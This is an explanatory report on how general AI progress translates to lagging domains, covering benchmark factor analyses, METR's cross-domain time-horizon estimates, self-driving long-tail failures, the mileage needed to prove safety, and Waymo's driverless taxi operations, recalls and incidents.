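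A forecast from general progress to a particular domain should be based on how scores in that domain change with general scores. Researchers could measure this for software because the same models had both a general score and a software score. The models have no housework scores, so these data can't be used to do the same for housework.

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores could be explained by a few hidden quantities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) chose twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard and studied 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks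 shared. In tests of human intelligence, the main factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of all variation, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, and this alone produces strong correlations between their scores on different tasks. These correlations therefore don't show that AI has a more general kind of intelligence than people do. If a school tested children aged five to fifteen, the best spellers would also jump furthest because older children do better at both, but spelling lessons would not be expected to improve their jumping.

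Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date could predict. The main factor's share fell to 59.6%, which is still large, though the data are consistent with anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. He also notes that the date trend includes real improvements, so removing it may remove some of the general capability he was looking for.

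Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as developers build more specialised models. In his data, one component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. These figures are weak evidence because they come from just eight and four models. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 gives 79% on a similar measure, though with different benchmarks.

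Reducing general progress to a single number may also discard some predictive information. Zhu hid one benchmark of professional or agentic work at a time and predicted it from the others. A single average score explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three-factor advantage disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, so it may not be robust.

Even a strong common factor wouldn't show why benchmark scores rise together, because the scores would look much the same under at least two possible explanations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes both. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

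The article gives a little evidence for the contingent explanation. After general capability, the next pattern in the data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. The Claude models were unusually good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics too.

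In a deep world, a lagging domain such as household robotics benefits whenever a laboratory improves its best model. In a contingent world, robots get better at chores only when somebody pays for robot training, which raises s_d in the formula but not θ.

David Rein, who works on METR's measurements, suggested a plausible position between the two in episode 47 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. He said that the methods developers use to improve software skills may be general even if the skills are not. Extending AI to other work would then be largely a commercial matter of applying known methods. But Rein also said that METR concentrates on software partly because a program can check the answers. Developers also depend on automatic checking when they train models, and much less of it is available for kitchen tasks.

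None of these datasets includes a physical task. The closest are three benchmarks listed by Ho and colleagues: PIQA, a set of written questions about how everyday objects behave; a test of predicting simple physics from pictures; and a test of answering questions about videos. A model can do well on all three without moving anything. Zhu's main analysis excluded the only benchmark that used images because too few models had scores on it. Epoch AI also publishes indices for particular fields, but lists only mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

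So the evidence for θ is strong for work that AI already does well, but it can't be used to estimate a_d for driving or housework. The nearest test is Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *VLM4VLA* (2026), in which vision-language models' general scores predicted how well the models controlled a robot in one simulator but not in two others.

### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, measures AI progress in several kinds of work, including driving, on one scale. METR selected nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading AI systems, and it ran almost no new tests. The benchmarks include science questions, contest mathematics, programming, operating a computer and answering questions about videos.

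For most of these, they used a formula much like the one above:

> log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here h is the system's 50% time horizon and t is the time a person needs for the task. The logarithm of h corresponds to θ, the logarithm of t to the task's difficulty, and β to a_d. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers also allowed for lucky guesses.

For benchmarks that publish results for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard tasks separately, the researchers found the values of h and β that best fitted the results. Other benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both values. For these, the researchers assumed a β of about 0.6, the average on METR's own software tasks, and found the horizon h that would produce the published score. With that β, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. They drew each trend using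 only systems that had set a new record.

When applied to METR's software tasks as a check, the overall-score method gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%. The estimates of task length were sometimes less reliable than the statistical method. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on a small sample. For programming contests, he based his estimates on how long similar problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews.

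In science questions, contest mathematics and software, the leading systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

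How long a gap of this size takes to close depends on the doubling time. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, that is a delay of about two years, which matches METR's estimate for computer use. At the Tesla rate, closing the gap would take more than nine years.

The method gave no meaningful time horizon for video, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Housework may have a similar problem. Tying a shoelace takes a person a few seconds and vacuuming a room takes several minutes, but only vacuuming is routine for robots. If the time a chore takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a robot, a robot's time horizon won't be much use for predicting which chores it can do.

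### The Tesla figures

The researchers used a different method for driving, because a drive has no natural end at which to mark it a success or failure. They counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the human taking over) as success at an hour-long task. They took the average distance between disengagements from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two apps used by Tesla owners. They left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and motorway driving equal weight, and converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on motorways.

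They then multiplied the average time between disengagements by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. This assumes that a failure is equally likely at every moment. A car that averages 60 minutes between disengagements has an even chance of driving about 42 minutes without one. The average is longer because a few drives are very long.

Under the same assumption, raising the chance of completing a given drive from 50% to 99% requires the average time between disengagements to become about 69 times as long. That is just over six doublings, which would take ten years at the Tesla rate, or nearly 13 years using the formula METR used for the other domains with a β of 0.6. Neither figure is a good forecast for driving as a whole. Waymo was already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel in 2025, so a forecast for the whole field based on Tesla would have been much too pessimistic.

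METR acknowledges that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data the comparison needed. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but the researchers could not tell exactly what those claims meant. The Tesla data may also be biased, because owners choose when to switch the software on and may use it mainly on roads it handles well. A disengagement doesn't necessarily mean the car made a dangerous mistake, since a driver may take over because the car is being slow.

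A deeper problem with using the comparison to support the general-factor model is that Tesla built its driving software separately from the language models that answer science questions. Exponential progress in both could come from a shared cause, or from two groups of engineers each working hard on their own problem. The slower rate in driving fits a low a_d just as well as it fits a bottleneck in Tesla's data or testing.

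The choice of benchmarks probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. People tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the tasks that developers can most easily train AI to do. The benchmarks barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also had very few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. It collected scores for a simulated robot arm but drew no conclusions about robots from them.

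### Later measurements

Since then, METR has mostly refined its measurements of software work. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's page of current results still refers readers to the earlier comparison for other domains, so its driving estimate is now well over a year old. By May 2026, the software tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, and measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

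*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis of the software figures, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those time estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size shifts a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months, and by two years if they double every 20 months.

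Some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If other domains also have a range in which longer tasks are barely harder, AI could appear to catch up very fast in a lagging domain and then slow down again.

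METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), covers skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly where a computer could check the result, but they were weaker where the work required judgement. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So progress in programming is an unreliable guide to progress in work that is harder to check, even among tasks done entirely on a computer.

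## Driving: how rare failures slow the removal of the driver

A car with nobody at the wheel has to be reliable over far more miles than anyone can cover in a demonstration. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Waymo's early cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He recalled the ride in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and described self-driving as nowhere near done.

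A car that makes a serious mistake every 100 miles will usually complete a short demonstration, so a perfect ride doesn't show whether the car is mediocre or excellent. Human drivers set a much higher standard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives US rates for 2013 of 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one reported crash about every 530,000 miles and one death about every 92 million. A car can fall well short of this standard with a driver on board, because the driver usually takes over when it fails. Without a driver, the same failure can cause a crash.

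### The long tail

Many of these failures happen in situations that engineers call the long tail. Each is uncommon, but there are so many that a car keeps encountering new ones. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street carrying a disco ball.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how rare unusual driving is in Waymo logs covering 6.4 million miles. They searched automatically for difficult scenes, such as construction zones or furniture in the road, and found 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03%. The published dataset includes a flock of birds and a falling scooter. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter about four miles of such driving in that time, but a fleet of several thousand taxis would encounter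 it every day.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things in an unfamiliar combination can be even harder for a self-driving car than strange objects. He gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to show "slow". Any decent training set has plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but it may have very few examples that show this difference.

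Training data can also lack situations that are common in the world. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

Waymo's recent recalls provide examples from a working service. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car away, though The Washington Times (2026) reports that it was empty and nobody was hurt.

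Waymo's cars have also had trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars in Phoenix driving past ramp-closure signs, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area driving between cones into closed freeway lanes on one day in May. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It updated the whole fleet in June. In November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that the two recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways.

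An improvement can also create a new failure. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified the cars as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions, and said it had fixed the software by mid-November. But Austin's school district recorded another violation in January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the fix in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

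### Why each improvement needs new data

Suppose a car fails once every 10,000 miles. If all its failures come from ten situations, each arising once every 100,000 miles, engineers can eliminate them by fixing those ten. If the failures come from 10,000 situations, each arising once every 100 million miles, the car fails just as often, but fixing ten situations removes only 0.1% of its failures. Koopman warned about this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). With enough rare surprises, a company may be unable to make a car safe just by test-driving it and fixing each failure that appears.

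A real car has both common and rare problems. Engineers encounter the common ones first and fix them, so the ones that remain are rarer. If they want 100 examples of a situation that arises once every 10,000 miles, they need about a million miles of driving. They need about ten million miles if it arises once every 100,000 miles, and about a billion if it arises once every ten million.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why even huge amounts of driving data may not help much. A neural network learns by making small adjustments based on batches of examples. If one example in a million shows a dangerous moment, nearly every batch contains nothing useful about danger. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the adjustments is then at least a million times greater than if the network trained on only the dangerous moments. Developers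 can reduce the problem by training on those moments alone, but they must first find them, and dangerous moments are often hard to define. A safer car also has fewer of them per mile, so each mile supplies less of the data needed to improve it.

Karpathy calls the process a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90% reliability to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. This is hard to reconcile with each step needing ten times as much driving, unless the fleet grows, or the tools for finding useful footage improve, about as fast. Tesla's fleet did grow enormously during his five years there. He thought the company had got through two or three nines in that time, though he wasn't sure of the number.

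General AI progress might shorten the long tail of rare failures. People usually learn to drive in under 100 hours, as Liu and Feng point out, and a driver who has never seen a disco ball in the street will still know to avoid the person carrying it. If general-purpose models have the same common sense, a car that uses one may not need examples of every situation. Patel put a version of this argument to Karpathy, who doubted that developers were getting so much without extra work.

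The general-factor and domain-bottleneck models differ on this point, and the evidence is still thin. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduced a set of 1,000 nine-second scenes, many of them with road closures, accidents or bad weather. As its title states, the reasoning models' driving did not yet follow their reasoning, so a model that correctly describes a closed road may still plan a path through it. The result dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

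### How long the doublings would take

If a car is equally likely to fail at every moment, then:

> chance of driving d miles without a failure = e^(−d/M)

Here M is the mean number of miles between failures. Setting the chance to 50% gives METR's factor of ln 2, or 0.69, so the 50% horizon doubles when M doubles.

Suppose a supervised car makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 1,000 miles. To match the human rate of one reported crash every 530,000 miles, it has to become about 500 times as reliable, which takes nine doublings. That would take 15 years at 20 months per doubling, METR's estimate for Tesla, or about five years at seven months, the doubling time METR originally found for software tasks.

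| Improvement needed | Doublings | Time at 20 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 5.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 9.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 500-fold | 9.0 | 15 years | 5.2 years |
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 22 years | 7.8 years |

The starting figure of 1,000 miles is invented, so none of these is a forecast for a real car. But two people can agree that a car is 500 times too unreliable and still disagree by ten years about when it will be ready. Philip Koopman gave an even wider range in his written evidence to a US House committee, *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). He thought the technology would easily need another 5 years to mature, and perhaps 25.

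A steady doubling time is also an assumption. Progress could slow as the remaining failures get rarer, or better training methods could speed it up.

Real cars also don't fail at a constant rate. They fail more often in bad weather or near roadworks, so a company can make its service more reliable by avoiding those conditions. If 90% of the failures happen in a small part of the driving that the company can avoid, the gap falls from 500-fold to 50-fold without any improvement in the software. At the slower rate, that saves more than five years. After the flood, Waymo similarly restricted where and when its cars could drive while its engineers worked on a permanent fix.

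### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Even if a car is safe enough, its developer still has to show that it is. Suppose the true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles with no fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. To bring that bound down to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

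This is the best case, because it allows no deaths. A car twice as safe as the average human driver would average between one and two deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail the test more than three-quarters of the time. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet that really was 20% better than people would have to drive to show it, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

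| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | Miles without one needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The human death rate is now almost the same as in 2013, though it rose to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 before falling again. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10, which would make the required distance about 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02. First-half rates are usually a little below the full-year rate, so this may overstate the improvement.

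The choice of comparison makes a bigger difference. In 2025 the estimated rate was 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico. A fleet would need to drive about 526 million miles without a death to match the Massachusetts rate, but 188 million to match New Mexico's. National figures also include motorcycles and high-speed rural roads, so they are a poor standard for a taxi that only drives in a city.

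One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner, as their own figures show. A few million miles can reveal whether a fleet injures people more often than human drivers do. Starting with less severe crashes is the most practical approach, but it supports a claim about deaths only if a car with fewer minor crashes also has fewer fatal ones. That may not hold for software, which could avoid nearly every minor collision at junctions and still, very occasionally, drive into a construction zone at speed.

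Another reply is that a developer already has reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road. One researcher raised this objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, and thought it more realistic to ask how much each mile adds to that confidence. This can reduce the mileage required, but the conclusion then depends partly on the quality of the earlier evidence.

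A fleet of 100 cars also looks small today. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. If each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over 13 months. But the public would be exposed to the risk before anyone knew how large it was. A message in the same mailing-list discussion compares this with aviation, where a regulator can look back and see that most types of airliner have been safe, but has to approve a new type before it has a safety record.

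The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same and that failures are independent, and neither is quite true. The school-bus problem appeared in a software release that went to about 3,000 vehicles, so millions of good miles with the previous version would not have revealed it. Cars running the same software can also all make the same mistake at once. Yoshida quotes Koopman's example of a power cut that puts out all the traffic lights in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If 98% of a thousand cars cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time.

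### Simulation as a substitute for miles

Developers can create dangerous situations in a simulator instead of waiting for them. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, gives the example of a car following another that suddenly brakes. Most random tests would be uninformative because nothing dangerous would happen in them.

Suppose the car in front brakes very hard once in every 10,000 journeys, and the car behind crashes in one of every 100 of those cases. The crash then happens once in a million journeys, so random testing would take about a million simulated journeys to produce one. A developer who simulates only the hard braking would get a crash in about 100 runs, and could multiply the crash rate in those runs by the frequency of hard braking to get the rate for ordinary driving.

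The result depends on the accuracy of those two numbers. If hard braking is ten times as common as estimated, the true crash rate is also ten times the estimate. If the simulated brakes grip better than real ones on a wet road, the car will look safer than it is. Liu and Feng warn that an inaccurate simulator can make a car seem either too safe or too dangerous. They add that many existing methods can handle only short scenes with a few moving objects.

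Developers check a simulator by comparing it with real driving. They have plenty of data on ordinary traffic but very little on the rare events they most need to simulate. They also can't test a situation unless they think of it or have a method that generates it. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as a supplement to road tests, but thought some uncertainty would remain even with both.

### Why a better car can have a worse supervisor

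Until a car is safe enough to drive by itself, somebody has to watch it, and watching gets harder as the car improves. A driver whose car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles has good reason to pay attention. If the car makes one every 10,000 miles, an ordinary driver may go nine months without having to intervene.

The crash rate depends on how often the car fails and how often the supervisor misses the failure. If the car fails every 100 miles and the supervisor misses one failure in 1,000, the car crashes every 100,000 miles. If the car improves a hundredfold, to one failure every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor gets bored and misses one in 20, it crashes every 200,000 miles, which is only half the original rate. If the supervisor misses one in five, the improved car crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as the original.

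These numbers are made up, but people's attention does lapse. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Google had a similar problem in 2013, when it let employees supervise cars that drove themselves on motorways. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. It dropped that product and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

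Professional supervisors can lose concentration too. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone.

A company can avoid the boredom by having someone help remotely only when the car signals for help. But the car's software must then detect when it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote helper may also need tens of seconds to understand what is happening, while the traffic around the car keeps moving.

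## Driving: what had to be added before driverless services worked

Waymo made driverless taxis work by combining better software with a limited service area, detailed maps, expensive sensors and people who help when a car gets stuck. These additions let it run a service without solving the general problem of driving anywhere, and the early forecasts mostly left them out.

### From a private car to a taxi fleet

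Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere, with nobody driving it from inside or remotely. People now mostly use the phrase for a taxi service. On the scale engineers use, a Level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions and a Level 4 car only in certain ones. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. No Level 5 car exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

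A driverless taxi fleet is a much easier goal than a self-driving private car. A car's owner may want to travel to a remote farm in a snowstorm, but a taxi company can refuse the trip. The company can also clean and check the sensors at a depot and take every car off the road when something goes wrong.

The cost of equipment also matters less for a driverless service than for a private car. In February 2026, Waymo's cars each gave about 133 rides a week. At that rate, an extra $50,000 of sensors and computers would add about $1.50 to the cost of each ride over five years. Few people would pay an extra $50,000 for a private car that spends most of the day parked.

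### The parts of a driverless service

The first part is the operational design domain. Waymo began in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and dry weather. It opened in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The five metropolitan areas in its published safety data get little or no snow. Denver, which opened to riders in September 2026, should be a harder test.

Before opening in a city, Waymo makes a detailed three-dimensional map of the city's lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car works out its position by comparing its sensor data with the map. The map also shows where the traffic lights are, so the software doesn't have to work out the layout of every junction from scratch. But roadworks can make a map wrong overnight, and then the car has to rely on its sensors.

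Waymo uses several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras capture colours and the text on signs but work poorly in darkness and glare. Lidar measures distance accurately in the dark, while radar measures speed directly and works better in fog and rain. If two sensors each miss an object 1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. The real benefit is smaller because a storm can affect all the sensors at once.

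In ambiguous situations, the car can contact a remote assistance agent, who looks at its camera images and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the software can reject the advice. It puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car going 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would be a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but it hardly matters when the car is waiting for an answer.

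Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars. Half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo told Congress that it had never driven its taxis remotely on US roads. Some staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they had done this only in training.

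In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often their cars need remote help, and all of them refused to answer (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*). California's regulator does publish a figure for Waymo. There were 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state between July and September, or about one every 200 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

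If Waymo's cars stop as often elsewhere, the four million miles they were driving each week in February would produce about 20,000 stops, or one per agent roughly every 36 minutes. One agent can therefore support about 40 cars, but the cars still need human help.

The advice can also be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Every company had told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

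Some problems require a person at the scene. Brooks writes that a car can't leave if its last passenger left a door open, so Waymo pays gig workers, found through an app, around $20 to close it. Tow-truck drivers use the same app to find broken-down cars. Waymo also has a US team that deals with the police and arranges towing after a collision.

Finally, a company needs permission. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether its cars may drive without a person inside, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2026, the commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties. A state can also withdraw permission, as California did after a crash in 2023.

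### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise. She was seriously injured but survived.

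The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Because of these errors, the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a problem. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", a state in which a car that can't continue is unlikely to cause further harm. Koopman (2024) drew on both investigations and argued that pulling over is inadequate in complicated situations. After hitting someone, a human driver would normally get out and look before moving the car. The taxi had nobody to do that, and its software had not correctly identified what had happened.

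On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise says one of the stated reasons was that it had failed to disclose the dragging when it met regulators the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*, 2024). But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

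Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, 2024, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*). In December 2024 GM stopped paying for the robotaxi programme, in which total investment since 2016 was more than $10 billion (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*).

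GM (2024) cited the time and money that a larger taxi service would need, and also growing competition, rather than the crash, when it decided to concentrate on driver assistance for private cars. Full autonomy remained its eventual goal. More capable software might have prevented the dragging, but it would not have made Cruise tell regulators about it or made the taxi business cheap.

### The San Francisco power cut

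On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across almost a third of the city. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city at the time.

Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But at some of them, the software requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. The waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars park and brought them back to its depots in groups.

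One agent can normally support dozens of cars because their problems come at different times. The power cut gave a large part of the fleet the same problem at once. Brooks concludes that Waymo had too few people on duty and had left a debugging feature in a large commercial service. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which may have contributed because a car without a connection can't get advice. Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long it took to answer them, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause mattered.

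More agents might not have been enough. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Particular cars would have had to move first, which is difficult to arrange if each agent deals with one car at a time.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. That should reduce the backlog next time, but it also removes a precaution that had worked in smaller power cuts. Axios raises the more serious possibility that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire.

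### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relays a report that the company is aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. With 20,000 cars, keeping February's ratio of agents to cars would require about 470 agents on duty at all times, up from 70 in February.

Most of the cars are in a few places. The September breakdown in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) has more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The service areas it lists add up to roughly 1,600 square miles, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a further expansion in October. The total is still only about 0.05% of US land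 area, although far more than 0.05% of Americans live in those areas.

Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. At the same number of rides per car, 4,000 cars would provide about 530,000 a week. Herger's estimate of 4 million a month, or over 900,000 a week, looks too high. Herger assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, more than Hubbard's data show for all of California in July or August.

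California's figures are more reliable because Waymo has to report them. It gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the weekly peak in April. Between July and September, its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand or cars may have been preparing for new areas, but there isn't enough data to tell.

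### How safe the cars are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
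| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo takes its own crashes from mandatory federal reports and the human ones from police records, and leaves out motorways. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo of the first 56.7 million miles.

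Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

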